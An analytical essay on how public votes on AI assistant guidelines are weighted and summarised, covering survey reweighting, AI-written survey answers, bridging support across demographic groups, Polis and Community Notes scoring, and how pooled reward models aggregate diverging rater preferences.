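Pollsters usually correct for several characteristics by raking. They adjust the weights until the age groups match the census, then until the education levels match, which throws the age groups off slightly, and repeat until everything fits. Voter Study Group's *Nationscape Methodology Representative Assessment* (2021) describes a large opt-in survey that used quotas and then raking, and reports little benefit from more complicated approaches. That is plausible for a single national percentage. Choosing the right characteristics matters more than the weighting method, since raking on age and sex would not have corrected the shortage of people worried about AI.

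Multilevel regression with poststratification (MRP) is a fuller remedy, and it is most useful for small groups. Researchers first divide the population into cells, one for every combination of characteristics. Five age bands, two sexes, six ethnic categories, four levels of education and three party labels make 720 cells. A vote of 1,000 people averages fewer than one and a half participants per cell, and many cells have none.

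A statistical model therefore estimates support in each cell from what participants with similar characteristics said. The estimate for older Hispanic women without a degree, for example, draws on the answers of older people, Hispanic people, women and people without degrees. The "multilevel" part determines how far the model trusts a small group's own answers. In simplified form, its estimate is

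*w* × (support in the group) + (1 − *w*) × (overall support), where *w* = *n* / (*n* + *k*)

Here *n* is the number of participants in the group, and *k* is large when groups generally differ little from one another. If overall support is 75% and groups typically differ from it by about ten points, *k* is about 19. The model then estimates 66% support in a group where five out of ten people say yes, because that result could easily be chance, and 52% in a group where 100 out of 200 say yes.

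Poststratification then combines the cells. If cell *j* contains *N*ⱼ people in the population and the model estimates support there at *θ*ⱼ, the estimate for the country is Σ*N*ⱼ*θ*ⱼ / Σ*N*ⱼ. The reweighting above is the same calculation with only three cells and no model.

MRP can correct some very lopsided samples. Before the 2012 US presidential election, Wei Wang, David Rothschild and colleagues polled Xbox users, 93% of whom were men, and their corrected estimates came close to the result. But they knew how participants had voted in 2008, and past votes strongly predict future ones. For AI guidelines, the best predictor in the published data is attitude to AI, which the census doesn't record, so researchers would have to use a survey such as Pew's to estimate how many people in each cell are worried about AI.

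Even then, MRP can't correct for differences between participants and other people in the same cell. A religious woman of 60 who is worried about AI may have joined Prolific because she likes computers. The model would use her answer to predict the answer of a neighbour who fits the same description but avoids computers. It also can't recover the views of people who are missing from the sample entirely, such as those without internet access. Konya and colleagues acknowledge that their process is limited to people who are generally online and comfortable with technology.

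### Careless answers and answers written by AI

Weighting also assumes that participants meant what they said. Pew Research Center's *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* points out that small payments for each survey encourage people to complete as many as they can. Some rush through and agree with everything.

Pew Research Center tested three ways of screening out unreliable respondents on an opt-in sample of 11,114 adults. Of these, 82% passed trap questions, which catch people who aren't paying attention, 52% passed an automated check, and only 36% could be matched to a voter file. The strictest screen is not necessarily the best, because trap questions nearly eliminated the tendency to say yes to everything, while matching to voter files made it worse. The sample came from a marketplace of many panels, and Prolific is generally better. *Representativeness and Response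 Validity Across Nine Opt-In Online Samples* finds that samples with demographic quotas are often more representative but less attentive, and that two attention checks early in a survey help. Konya and colleagues report no such checks.

Since 2023 researchers have worried more about survey answers written by AI. In 2025 the political scientist Sean Westwood showed that a language model could complete online surveys without being detected, and he later won a prize for the work (Dartmouth, *Sean Westwood Wins PNAS Prize for AI Polling Study*, 2026). In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object that he did not distinguish people who consult a chatbot from programs that complete surveys on their own, and that such a program would have to build a credible account on a platform such as Prolific. The journal rejected their reply, and two of its five authors have worked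 for or advised Prolific.

Estimates of how many participants are programs vary widely. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* tested 5,200 respondents on ten platforms. It detected programs in 11 to 16% of cases on Amazon's Mechanical Turk and at most 1% on the other platforms, and found that differences in the quality of human answers mattered several times more than programs did. Its lead author, Andrew Gordon, works for Prolific, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* found that between 6 and 41% of participants on seven platforms failed its tests, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person.

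The best evidence on people consulting chatbots comes from Sehgal and colleagues, who measured it directly instead of inferring it from the answers. They compared the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific members with records of the 712,930 studies those members had completed. ChatGPT had helped with 1% of the studies. Two-thirds of the members had used it at least once, but 5% of members accounted for 64% of the cases. The records begin in December 2022, so they cover the period of the votes on the guidelines, and they show no detectable increase in use over time. The comparison may miss some use, because three-quarters of the members also used other AI services more than once a month. Members also risk little by breaking the rules, since researchers paid them in all 60 decided cases where the instructions had clearly prohibited AI.

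At these rates, AI-generated answers can't have changed the final votes much. If 5% of the participants in the medical vote had been programs or careless people who always said yes, support among the rest would have been 73.7% instead of 75%. The shortage of participants worried about AI is a much bigger problem for the results.

The earlier dialogues were more vulnerable to AI-written replies, because GPT-4 drafted the clauses from what participants wrote. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) reports a survey with several open questions, which found signs of AI use among fewer than 10% of participants on Prolific and over 80% on Mechanical Turk. There were no signs of it among 50 Prolific participants who were asked not to use AI. A few AI-written replies out of 250 would hardly affect a percentage, but a single popular reply could supply the argument for a clause. The reply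 that Konya and colleagues match to their clause on reputable medical sources is one polished sentence of about forty words, which says assistants should "emphasize the importance of consulting with a qualified healthcare professional". A careful participant may well have written it, but chatbots write like that too, and research that Xu and Malkin cite found that human judges are barely better than chance at telling the difference.

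## Support in the least favourable group

A set of guidelines can win high overall support even if most people in one part of the public reject it. Bridging support is meant to reveal this. If *s*₁ to *s*ₙ are the levels of support in *n* groups, it is the lowest of them:

*b* = min(*s*₁, …, *s*ₙ)

Suppose three groups are the same size. One set of guidelines has 90% support in two of them and 60% in the third, while another set has 72% in all three. The first has more supporters overall (80% compared with 72%), but the second has higher bridging support (72% compared with 60%).

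Konya and colleagues liken this measure to the ideas of John Rawls, the political philosopher who argued in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that economic inequalities are just only if they benefit the people who are worst off. Economists turned this into a rule called max-min, which selects the policy whose worst-off person fares best. Bridging support measures the support of groups rather than the well-being of individuals, and both differences weaken the link to Rawls. The group that likes the guidelines least may be perfectly well off. The guidelines may also serve someone badly even though the groups she belongs to mostly like them, for example if she can't afford the doctor that the assistant keeps recommending.

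Peace negotiations provide a more practical reason to look at the least favourable group. An agreement that 90% of one side and 40% of the other accept will probably fail, however large the first side is. By 2025 the UN had run more than 60 collective dialogues on Remesh, including one during ceasefire negotiations in Libya. Konya, Thorburn and colleagues (2025), in *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground*, describe a similar effort in 2024 with more than 100 peacebuilders from three sides: Israeli Jews, Palestinian citizens of Israel, and Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza. They expected unequal turnout, and a simple average would have favoured the largest side, whereas the minimum gives every side equal power. At least 84% of each side agreed with every statement they published. The participants all already worked for peace, so this doesn't show what most Israelis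 or Palestinians thought.

Each side's support matters separately in a conflict because any side can walk out. Demographic groups in a national vote, such as Americans aged 35 to 44, can't opt out of the rules for AI assistants, so support in the least favourable group is mainly a check that the rules don't neglect a group. The value of this check depends on which groups the researchers include.

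### The 19 groups

Konya and colleagues divided participants by six characteristics into 19 groups of at least 100 people each. The group sizes below are calculated from the published make-up of the medical sample, assuming 1,000 voters. The other two samples were similar. Bold type marks the lowest support for each set of guidelines.

| Group | Approximate size | Medical advice (%) | Wars and conflicts (%) | Vaccine information (%) |
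|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 18–24 | 110 | 72 | 86 | 83 |
| Aged 25–34 | 190 | 72 | 82 | 80 |
| Aged 35–44 | 180 | 75 | 78 | 73 |
| Aged 45–54 | 170 | 81 | 82 | 82 |
| Aged 55 and over | 350 | 74 | 79 | 77 |
| Men | 480 | 80 | 82 | 82 |
| Women | 500 | **70** | 79 | 75 |
| Christian | 490 | 78 | 82 | 76 |
| Religious, not Christian | 100 | 77 | **75** | 79 |
| Non-religious | 410 | **70** | 81 | 81 |
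| White | 660 | 75 | 81 | 78 |
| Black | 150 | **70** | 82 | 86 |
| Other race | 190 | 76 | 79 | 74 |
| High school or less | 530 | **70** | 79 | 76 |
| College or bachelor's degree | 330 | 81 | 81 | 82 |
| Master's, PhD or equivalent | 140 | 79 | 85 | 77 |
| Democrat | 350 | 78 | 85 | 87 |
| Independent | 380 | 72 | 79 | 76 |
| Republican | 260 | 74 | 77 | **72** |

On medical advice, support was lowest, at 70%, among four groups: women, non-religious participants, Black participants and people with a high school education or less. Only one of these groups was small, and women and the least educated group each made up about half the sample, so the least favourable group isn't necessarily a minority. Support differed more between men and women (ten points) than between the political parties (at most six).

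The parties differed much more on the vaccine guidelines. Support was 87% among Democrats, 76% among independents and 72% among Republicans, still a large majority. Black participants were among the least supportive of the medical guidelines, but only Democrats were more supportive of the vaccine guidelines. No group was the least supportive of all three sets, although women were less supportive than men of each.

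Support on wars and conflicts was lowest, at 75%, among religious people who aren't Christian. The sample for this topic included about 120 of them. According to the published percentages, roughly 20 were Jewish, 10 Muslim and 10 Hindu, and the rest chose "other". Jewish and Muslim participants could have quite different concerns about how an assistant describes a war, but there were far too few of them to report each group's support separately.

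Merging small groups can hide a low figure, because support in the merged group always lies between the figures for its parts. Splitting a group either lowers the minimum or leaves it unchanged. Requiring at least 100 people per group makes statistical sense, but it tends to raise bridging support. Leaving out a relevant division, such as attitude to AI, also tends to raise it. For example, support for the medical guidelines fell to 54% among those most worried about AI. Support in combined groups, such as non-religious women, could also be lower than among non-religious people or women overall.

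### How firm the floor is

The 95% margin of error for support *s* among *m* randomly chosen people is 1.96 × √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*m*). The margin is 2.7 points for the 75% overall support for the medical guidelines, about 4 points for women, and 7 to 9 points for a group of 100 to 150 people with 70% support. True support among religious non-Christians, measured at 75%, could therefore easily be 68% or 82%.

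This is the best case, because it assumes a random sample that needs no weighting. In one of its surveys, Pew Research Center (2025) gives a margin of 5.1 points for the 599 people born in the 1990s and 4.2 points for the 957 born in the 1960s. The simple formula gives 4.0 and 3.2 points. Reweighting the 2023 votes to correct their skew would widen their margins in the same way. Pew also shows margins in some of its graphics when a group's effective sample is below 100, after allowing for the precision lost through weighting. Konya and colleagues print no margins beside their 19 figures.

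Choosing the lowest of 19 uncertain figures introduces another error. If true support were 75% in every group, the measured figures would still vary by chance. A rough calculation that treats the groups as independent puts the lowest at about 70% on average, the same as the bridging support reported for medical advice.

Economists face the same problem when they estimate the lowest of several limits. *Intersection Bounds* (Chernozhukov, Lee and Rosen, 2009) warns that such estimates can be badly biased in finite samples. The paper adjusts each estimate for its precision before taking the minimum, so a very imprecise one is less likely to determine the result.

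Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, found a related problem in tests of whether software works equally well for different groups. When they simulated 5,000 people divided into 5 to 150 groups, the measured gap between the best and worst groups was, on average, larger than the true gap. Their remedy takes the variance of the group results, a measure of their spread, and subtracts the average variance that chance alone would produce.

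In the 2023 votes, the standard deviation of support for the medical guidelines across the five age groups falls from 3.7 points to 1.7 after this correction, so most of the age differences could be noise. For the vaccine guidelines, the standard deviation across the three parties falls only from 7.8 points to 7.4, so the party division is almost certainly real.

Chance alone doesn't fully explain the low support for the medical advice guidelines in the least favourable groups either. The ten-point difference between men and women is based on nearly 500 people of each sex and is more than three times its standard error, the typical size of a chance deviation. The eleven-point difference between people with a high school education or less and people with a college education is equally hard to attribute to chance. The figure for Black participants is much less certain because it is based on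 about 150 people.

"No less than 70%" correctly describes the participants in the medical vote. As an estimate of true support in the least favourable group, it is probably a little too low, since the lowest result tends to come from a group that came out low by chance. But it doesn't establish that true support is at least 70% in every group. To say with 95% confidence that every group exceeds some level, that level must lie below each group's lower limit, *s* − 1.645 × its standard error. The lowest of these limits can be too high only if the limit for the truly least supportive group is too high, which happens at most about 5% of the time, so no further correction for the number of groups is needed.

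For medical advice, Black participants have the lowest limit, at 70 − 1.645 × 3.7, or about 64%. The same calculation gives roughly 68% for vaccines and for wars and conflicts. A careful claim would therefore be that, among people like those on Prolific, support in each of the 19 groups is at least 64% for medical advice and 68% for the other two topics. These figures are lower than 70 to 75%, but they are still a comfortable majority in every group.

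### Between the average and the minimum

A strict minimum ignores 18 of the 19 groups, and an average can ignore the objections of a small one. Konya and colleagues offer a general formula for the ground between them. If group *j* has support *s*ⱼ and makes up a fraction *p*ⱼ of the population, the score is

*R* = Σ *w*ⱼ*s*ⱼ / Σ *w*ⱼ, where *w*ⱼ = exp[α(*b* − *s*ⱼ)] × *p*ⱼᵝ

The first parameter, α, sets how much extra weight the least supportive groups get. At 0 they get none, and the extra weight grows as α increases. The second, β, sets how much group size matters. At 1 each group counts in proportion to its size, and at 0 all groups count equally.

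The vaccine vote shows what the parameters do. Democrats, independents and Republicans made up 35, 36 and 28% of that sample, and their support was 0.87, 0.76 and 0.72. With α at 10 and β at 0, Republicans have a weight of 1. Independents are 0.04 above the minimum, so their weight is exp(−0.4), or 0.67. Democrats are 0.15 above it, which makes their weight exp(−1.5), or 0.22. The score is then

(72 + 0.67 × 76 + 0.22 × 87) / (1 + 0.67 + 0.22) ≈ 75

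| α | β | What counts | Score for vaccine guidelines (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Each party by its size | 78.8 |
| 0 | 0 | Each party equally | 78.3 |
| 10 | 1 | Size, with extra weight for low support | 75.6 |
| 10 | 0 | Equal parties, with extra weight for low support | 75.2 |
| Very large | 0 | Only the least supportive party | 72.0 |

Group size hardly matters here because the parties are similar in size. The degree of aversion to low support changes the result by almost seven points, and the data cannot determine the right degree. Konya and colleagues treat the choice of measure as an open question whose answer may depend on the situation.

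The formula can also lower the score when a group's support rises. With α at 10 and β at 0, if only Democratic support changed, rising from 87% to 100%, the score would fall from 75.2 to 74.5, because the drop in the Democrats' weight would more than offset their added support. This happens whenever a group's support exceeds the score by more than 1/α, which here is ten points. A measure of public backing shouldn't fall when more people say yes, so a developer who wanted a softened minimum would do better with a different formula. The strict minimum and the ordinary average don't have this fault.

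### Letting the votes define the groups

So far, all the groups come from questions about who the participants are. Polis, an online platform on which people write short statements and vote on one another's, uses groups based on what they think. It places participants on a map so that those who vote alike are close together, and then divides the map into clusters. A statement's group-aware consensus is the product of the shares who agree in each cluster:

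consensus = *s*₁ × *s*₂ × … × *s*ₙ

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project used this measure to write a constitution for a chatbot. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports that 1,002 Americans contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates and unusable statements, which left 275. The software found two opinion clusters, one nearly twice as large as the other. The researchers then took statements in order of consensus, highest first, until they had 95 separate ideas, the number in Anthropic's existing constitution. This put the cut-off at a score of 0.723, roughly what 85% agreement in each cluster would produce.

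Huang and colleagues chose the product partly to guard against a "tyranny of the majority". *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) nevertheless describes the process as "a kind of rule by the majority". That description is too harsh for the two clusters, because a product of 0.723 requires at least 72% agreement in each, however small. It is fairer for people whose views are rare in both clusters, because the measure does not protect them.

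Opinion clusters are a harder test than demographic groups, because the software separates people who vote differently. Men and women may agree about vaccines because opinion on the subject was never divided by gender. *Bridging Systems* (2023) uses "bridging" for any process that increases mutual understanding and trust across divides, and high support in the least favourable group is hardly evidence of that if the groups weren't divided. But clusters depend on which statements people voted on, and they have only labels such as "Group B", so a Black participant can't use them to find out whether other Black people accept a rule.

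Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X, needs no groups. Volunteers write notes to add context to posts, and other volunteers rate whether the notes are helpful. Under an early version, a note needed 84% favourable ratings, which made the system vulnerable to coordinated abuse. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe its replacement, which predicts each rating as

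rating = μ + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ

Here μ is the general tendency to find notes helpful, *i*ᵤ is the rater's leniency, *f*ᵤ is the rater's viewpoint and *f*ₙ is the note's slant. The note's score is *i*ₙ, its appeal after allowing for the other terms. According to *Rescuing Counterspeech* (2024), the software learns whichever differences in viewpoint best explain how people vote. Nobody labels the raters as liberal or conservative.

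In a simplified case, let μ be 0.5, let all raters be equally lenient, and let their viewpoints be either +1 or −1. Ninety people on one side and ten on the other rate a note, and 90% of the larger side but only 10% of the smaller find it helpful, so 82 of the 100 ratings are favourable. The model gives this note a slant of 0.4 and an appeal of zero, since 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9 and 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1. A second note that 75% of each side finds helpful has no slant and an appeal of 0.25. Community Notes therefore favours the second note, although the first would win a simple vote.

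In this simplified form, appeal follows the midpoint between the two sides, regardless of how many people are on each. It therefore rewards broad support in a different way from the other two measures:

| Support on the two sides (%) | Minimum (%) | Polis product | Midpoint (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 and 80 | 80 | 0.64 | 80 |
| 60 and 100 | 60 | 0.60 | 80 |
| 80 and 90 | 80 | 0.72 | 85 |
| 75 and 97 | 75 | 0.73 | 86 |

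A statement with 75 and 97% support in the two groups would have passed the cut-off for Anthropic's public constitution, while one with 80 and 90% would have narrowly failed, despite having more support in its less favourable group. The midpoint is even more forgiving of low support in one group, since it gives 60 and 100% the same score as 80 and 80%. In practice, the minimum and the product usually rank statements similarly when there are two clusters, as *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (Dong, Thorburn and colleagues, 2026) found in four Polis discussions. With more groups, the product soon becomes hard to interpret. For nineteen groups with 75% support each, it would be 0.004.

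Community Notes can miss disputes that don't follow the main division among raters, because it describes each viewpoint with a single number. According to *Two Fault Lines* (2026), X still uses only one number to avoid mistaking chance patterns for real ones, and expects to use more as its data grow.

### Vetoes and bland rules

One objection to using the minimum is that it gives each group a veto. A rule with 95% support in 18 groups and 60% in the nineteenth ranks below a rule with 70% in every group. Konya and colleagues acknowledge that the least agreeable group completely dominates the measure.

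Reporting the minimum next to the overall figure does no harm. The veto matters when the minimum decides which proposals survive, as it did after the first dialogues, where the groups were much smaller than in the final votes. For example, the paper gives agreement in seven groups by age, religion and gender for two of the vaccine replies that tied at 55% overall. The lowest figure for the reply in favour of relying on the CDC was 49%, among non-religious participants. The lowest for the reply that people should wait for proper human studies was 51%, among people aged 55 and over. Across these groups, the minimum therefore favours the reply against taking the vaccine by two points, which is well within the two groups' margins of error of about 9 and 11 points. The facilitators chose the clauses by hand afterwards, which limited the damage such a ranking could do, but a fully automated process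 would need a more reliable measure.

Konya and colleagues addressed this risk in their later work with the peacebuilders. They point out that comparing many groups can exclude a statement that bridges the most important division, only because the software predicts, perhaps wrongly, low agreement in one subgroup. They therefore kept statements that did well on either the minimum or a score based on Community Notes. One poor estimate is then less likely to eliminate a good proposal, but more weak proposals reach the next stage.

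Critics may also suspect that a minimum favours bland rules, because people who disagree can each read a vague sentence in their own way. Dong and colleagues, including Konya, tested this and expected to confirm it. They measured ambiguity by asking raters whether a rule permits each case in a series of concrete cases. If a share *x* of the raters answer yes, the rule's ambiguity for that case is 4*x*(1 − *x*), which is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when they are evenly split. A nine-to-one split gives 0.36. The rule's ambiguity score is the average across the cases.

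They applied this to one Polis discussion about ride-hailing in Taiwan and three about climate policy in Austria, measuring bridging by the lower of the two clusters' agreement rates. More ambiguous statements didn't reliably have more support across the clusters in any of the four discussions. In another set of statements, which an AI system had drafted for small discussion groups in the UK, greater ambiguity seems to have weakened support without winning over opponents. Fewer people agreed strongly with the more ambiguous statements, more agreed slightly or stayed neutral, and almost the same share disagreed.

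This evidence is useful but indirect. The raters in these discussions were language models, and their scores correlated only moderately (0.48) with human scores in a separate test on 20 campus speech policies. A rule can also be clear but bland. The vaccine clause telling the assistant to always suggest consulting a medical professional is clear, and 94% supported it, probably because few people see a reason to object. Dong and colleagues' results therefore weaken the objection that a minimum rewards vague wording, but not the objection that it rewards undemanding rules.

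The 2023 process also produced some more substantive clauses, such as the one that puts medical journals above drug companies. The process works less well when no position has much support in every group and the developer still has to choose one. Konya and colleagues suggest then counting approval across the whole population rather than in each group, which would again let a large majority outvote a small group.

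## How averages hide disagreement

A group's level of support is itself an average. If 70% of women back the medical guidelines, support could be close to 70% in every subgroup of women, or much higher in some than in others. Konya and colleagues split participants by only one characteristic at a time, so readers can't tell from the 19 figures which is true.

### Non-religious women

Women and non-religious participants were both among the groups with the lowest support for the medical guidelines, at 70%, but support among non-religious women could have been lower. If non-religious women made up 18% of the sample and non-religious men 22%, which fits the published totals, and 90% of these men supported the guidelines, then 46% of the women did. Out of every 100 participants, 40 would be non-religious, and 28 of those 40 would support the guidelines. The men would make up 22 × 0.9 = 19.8 of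 the 28 supporters, leaving 8.2 of the 18 women.

| Support in this hypothetical case (share of the sample) | Non-religious | Religious | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 46% (18%) | 84% (32%) | 70% |
| Men | 90% (22%) | 72% (26%) | 80% |
| Both | 70% | 78% | 75% |

The totals in the last row and column match the published results, but most participants in this intersection (those who belong to both groups) would not support the guidelines. Counting them as a separate group would lower bridging support from 70% to 46%.

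In this extreme case, support would have to be much higher among religious women than non-religious women, and much lower among religious men than non-religious men. If the gap between men and women were about the same among religious and non-religious people, support among non-religious women would be about 65%. With these group sizes, the published figures allow anything from 33% to 87%. The real figure is unpublished, but Konya and colleagues provide links to their code and data, so anyone could compute it if the released data connect each participant's vote to their gender and religion.

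An intersection of about 180 people is large enough to report, with a margin of error of about seven points. Most of the 148 intersections of two characteristics are smaller. A multilevel model can estimate support in them, but only if it allows the effect of one characteristic to depend on another. A model that only adds an effect for being a woman to an effect for having no religion would estimate about 65% support in the hypothetical case and miss the problem.

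Reversals of this kind do occur. In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) analysed four collections of ratings of how hateful, toxic or offensive online comments were. In one, with 1,385 raters, no personal characteristic had a reliable effect by itself, but age and ideology did in combination. Older people gave lower ratings than younger people among conservatives but higher ratings among liberals, so a table of ratings by age alone would have shown almost no difference.

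### What a person's group reveals

Finer groups help only if people who share characteristics also tend to share opinions. In the medical vote, this was true only to a small extent. One way to measure it is to ask how much of the variation in individual votes a characteristic accounts for. If *s* is overall support, and group *j* has support *s*ⱼ and makes up a fraction *p*ⱼ of the sample, the share is

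Σ *p*ⱼ(*s*ⱼ − *s*)² / *s*(1 − *s*)

This measure is 0 if every group has the same level of support, and 1 if everyone in some groups says yes and no one in the others does. The figures below are derived from the published results.

| Characteristic | Gap between highest and lowest support (points) | Share of variation in votes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Education | 11 | 1.5 |
| Gender | 10 | 1.3 |
| Religion | 8 | 0.8 |
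| Age | 9 | 0.5 |
| Party | 6 | 0.4 |
| Race | 6 | 0.2 |
| Attitude to AI | 33 | 8.6 |

The six demographic characteristics add up to less than 5%, even before subtracting their overlap. Answers to one question about whether AI is more exciting or more worrying account for nearly twice as much as all six combined.

The low share means that knowing someone's gender barely helps to guess their vote. But a ten-point gap between men and women is still a real difference, and a company should want to know about it. The calculation also ignores combinations of traits. In the hypothetical table, gender and religion account for about 2% of the variation when taken separately, but 13% together.

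The ecological fallacy is the mistake of inferring an individual's view from her group's average. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023) applied the term to software that uses people's demographic characteristics to predict how they will rate texts. Most of the evidence comes from such ratings, which are fairly similar to the judgements used in preference training.

*Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough test. It combined five datasets with 147,297 ratings by 2,614 people. Four covered the intimacy, offensiveness, politeness or sentiment of messages, and in the fifth, 104 people judged whether 350 conversations with a chatbot were safe. The researchers trained a small language model to predict each person's rating of a text, first from the text alone and then with either the rater's age, gender, race and education or an arbitrary number identifying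 the rater.

When the model was trained on other ratings by the same people, demographic details improved its predictions, but each rater's identifying number improved them much more. Adding the details to the number made no substantial difference. For people whose ratings weren't in the training data, the details were almost useless. Demographic details had helped mainly with raters whose combination of characteristics was unique in the data, so the model had used the combination to identify individuals. Individuals had consistent rating habits, but the model couldn't predict those habits from their demographic groups.

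Group differences can look more certain than they are when an analysis ignores individual raters' habits. *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (2023) reported that, on a five-point scale of offensiveness, Black raters scored Reddit comments 0.18 points higher than the comparison group and Hispanic raters scored them 0.41 points lower. The data came from 262 people who gave about 50 ratings each, so a few unusually lenient Hispanic raters could produce such a difference. Maurer and colleagues reanalysed the data, adjusting for each rater's general leniency, and found no reliable effect of any characteristic by itself. They suggest that this adjustment may explain why their results differ. Their method also pushes small, uncertain effects towards zero, so it was likely to find fewer effects anyway.

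Raters' opinions about the particular comment predicted their toxicity ratings much better. In the largest of the four collections, only two of the raters' recorded characteristics mattered in all three samples analysed: whether the rater minded seeing the comment, and whether the rater thought the site should remove it. This is not very surprising, because wanting a comment removed is close to judging it toxic.

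Some results are hard to reconcile with the view that demographics hardly matter. *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023) found that demographic details improved predictions of individual ratings by 10%, as much as the raters' survey answers did, and that the two together improved them by 22%. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) found that a chatbot's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups, though ranks exaggerate small differences when chatbots are nearly tied.

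How much demographic groups differ depends on the subject and the range of people asked. In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), people labelled social media posts about a US election. The strongest association was between a rater's ideology and the label "speculation", at 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the significant associations with education were between about 0.07 and 0.13. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) attributes 92% of the variation in whether people called a tweet sexist to the tweets themselves, which leaves at most 8% for the raters' demographics. But the odds of calling a tweet sexist were about one-seventeenth as high for raters from Africa as for the comparison group, a difference that a sample drawn only from the United States can't reveal.

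Konya and colleagues mention in a footnote that they could instead have grouped people by their votes, as Polis does. This can become circular, because bridging support is automatically zero if everyone who opposes the guidelines is put in one group. Researchers would need to form the groups from other answers, for example by asking the 1,000 final voters a few questions about doctors, vaccines and AI before showing them any guidelines. Demographic groups would still be worth reporting, because a rule can burden one group in particular even when its members disagree about the rule.

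### One reward for everyone

The public could vote on the written guidelines and see the result by group. In preference training, however, developers usually pool the raters' choices without recording who made them, then train a single reward model on all of them.

Suppose that users ask an assistant about a mild fever. Sixty out of 100 raters prefer a plain answer, and 40 prefer the same answer with a reminder to see a doctor. In the standard model of such choices, the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that answer *a* beats answer *b* depends on their rewards *r*:

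P(*a* beats *b*) = e^*r*(*a*) / (e^*r*(*a*) + e^*r*(*b*))

A probability of 60% means the plain answer's reward is higher by ln(60/40), or about 0.41. A developer who trains the assistant to maximise reward will get the plain answer every time, not 60% of the time. The same would happen if the raters split 51 to 49.

In practice, developers also penalise the assistant for moving too far from the original model, which makes the result less extreme. If the original model gave both answers equally often and *β* is the strength of the penalty, the trained model's odds of giving the plain answer are 1.5^(1/*β*) to 1. These odds match the raters' 60 to 40 split when *β* is 1, but the plain answer appears 98% of the time when *β* is 0.1.

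The losses can also accumulate. If people split 60 to 40 on each of three unrelated matters, such as length, formality and reminders, and an assistant follows the majority every time, only 22% get what they prefer on all three, and 6% get it on none. Gârbacea (2026) makes this point in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* about users who are in the minority on several dimensions at once.

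In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity, mood or instructions. They prove that if every pair of answers is equally likely to come up and there is enough data, a pooled reward model ranks answers by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others on average.

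The Borda count follows the majority when there are two answers, but it may not when there are three. For example, a third answer might only refer the user to a doctor. The 60 raters rank the plain answer first, the one with a reminder second and the referral last. The other 40 rank the reminder first, the referral second and the plain answer last. The answer with the reminder then wins the Borda count, although most raters prefer the plain answer.

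| Answer | Wins against plain answer (%) | Wins against answer with reminder (%) | Wins against referral (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | – | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Answer with reminder | 40 | – | 100 | 70 |
| Referral only | 40 | 0 | – | 20 |

The answer with a reminder now comes first, although 60% of raters still prefer the plain answer. This is arguably a good outcome, since everybody finds the reminder at least tolerable. But it won only because the raters also saw a referral, which nobody liked best. Whoever chooses the candidate answers can therefore affect which one wins, even if the raters' opinions stay the same.

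Raters can also change the outcome by misreporting their preferences. If the 60 pretended to prefer the referral to the reminder, the reminder's average would fall to 40% and the plain answer would win. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that this incentive, long known from elections, also exists in preference training.

Their main example concerns strength of feeling. A chatbot helps school students apply to college, and raters choose whether its answers should mention the Pell Grant, a federal grant for students from poorer families. Suppose that 80% of the students are well off and lose one point of benefit each from reading about a grant they can't get, while the other 20% gain 20 points each. Mentioning the grant brings an average benefit of 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2 points, but 80% of the choices are against mentioning it, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

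More data would not help, because everyone would make exactly the same choices if the poorer students gained only one point each, even though mentioning the grant would then do more harm than good on average. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method that learns only from such comparisons can always recover the average benefit. The pooled ranking does match the average benefit when people's differences amount to the same kind of random noise for every answer. The researchers also see some danger in giving full weight to strong feelings, since this would favour whoever has the most extreme ones.

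They propose that the reward model should predict a range of scores for each answer instead of one. A developer can take a wide range as a sign that people, or their reasons, differ. They tested this on a public dataset in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, but left that distinction out of the model's input. In one version of the method, the answers accounted for 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data. When the researchers mixed the two, the figure fell to 53%, which correctly indicated that the model lacked information about what each rater had judged.

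The ranges also helped with safety. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful answers, the ordinary pooled reward model scored the harmful answer above the safe one 25% of the time. Another version of the new method that judged each answer by the bottom of its range did so 13% of the time and was only two points less accurate about helpfulness. But the disagreement here was between two sets of instructions, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method detects disagreement between groups of people.

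### Training for the worst-served group

Max-min training, which Chakraborty and colleagues proposed in 2024, applies the idea behind bridging support to the model itself. The developer trains a separate reward model for each group, then adjusts the assistant to maximise the reward for whichever group currently has the lowest, with the usual penalty for moving away from the original model.

Suppose the plain answer and the one with a reminder are each worth 1 to the people who prefer that answer and 0 to everyone else. Max-min training then produces each answer half the time. The smaller group does much better than under pooling, but the share of people who get their preferred answer falls from 60% to 50%. If the smaller group made up only 1% of users, the share would fall from 99% to 50%. The method makes more sense when a third answer suits both groups reasonably well, because it will then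 tend to produce that answer.

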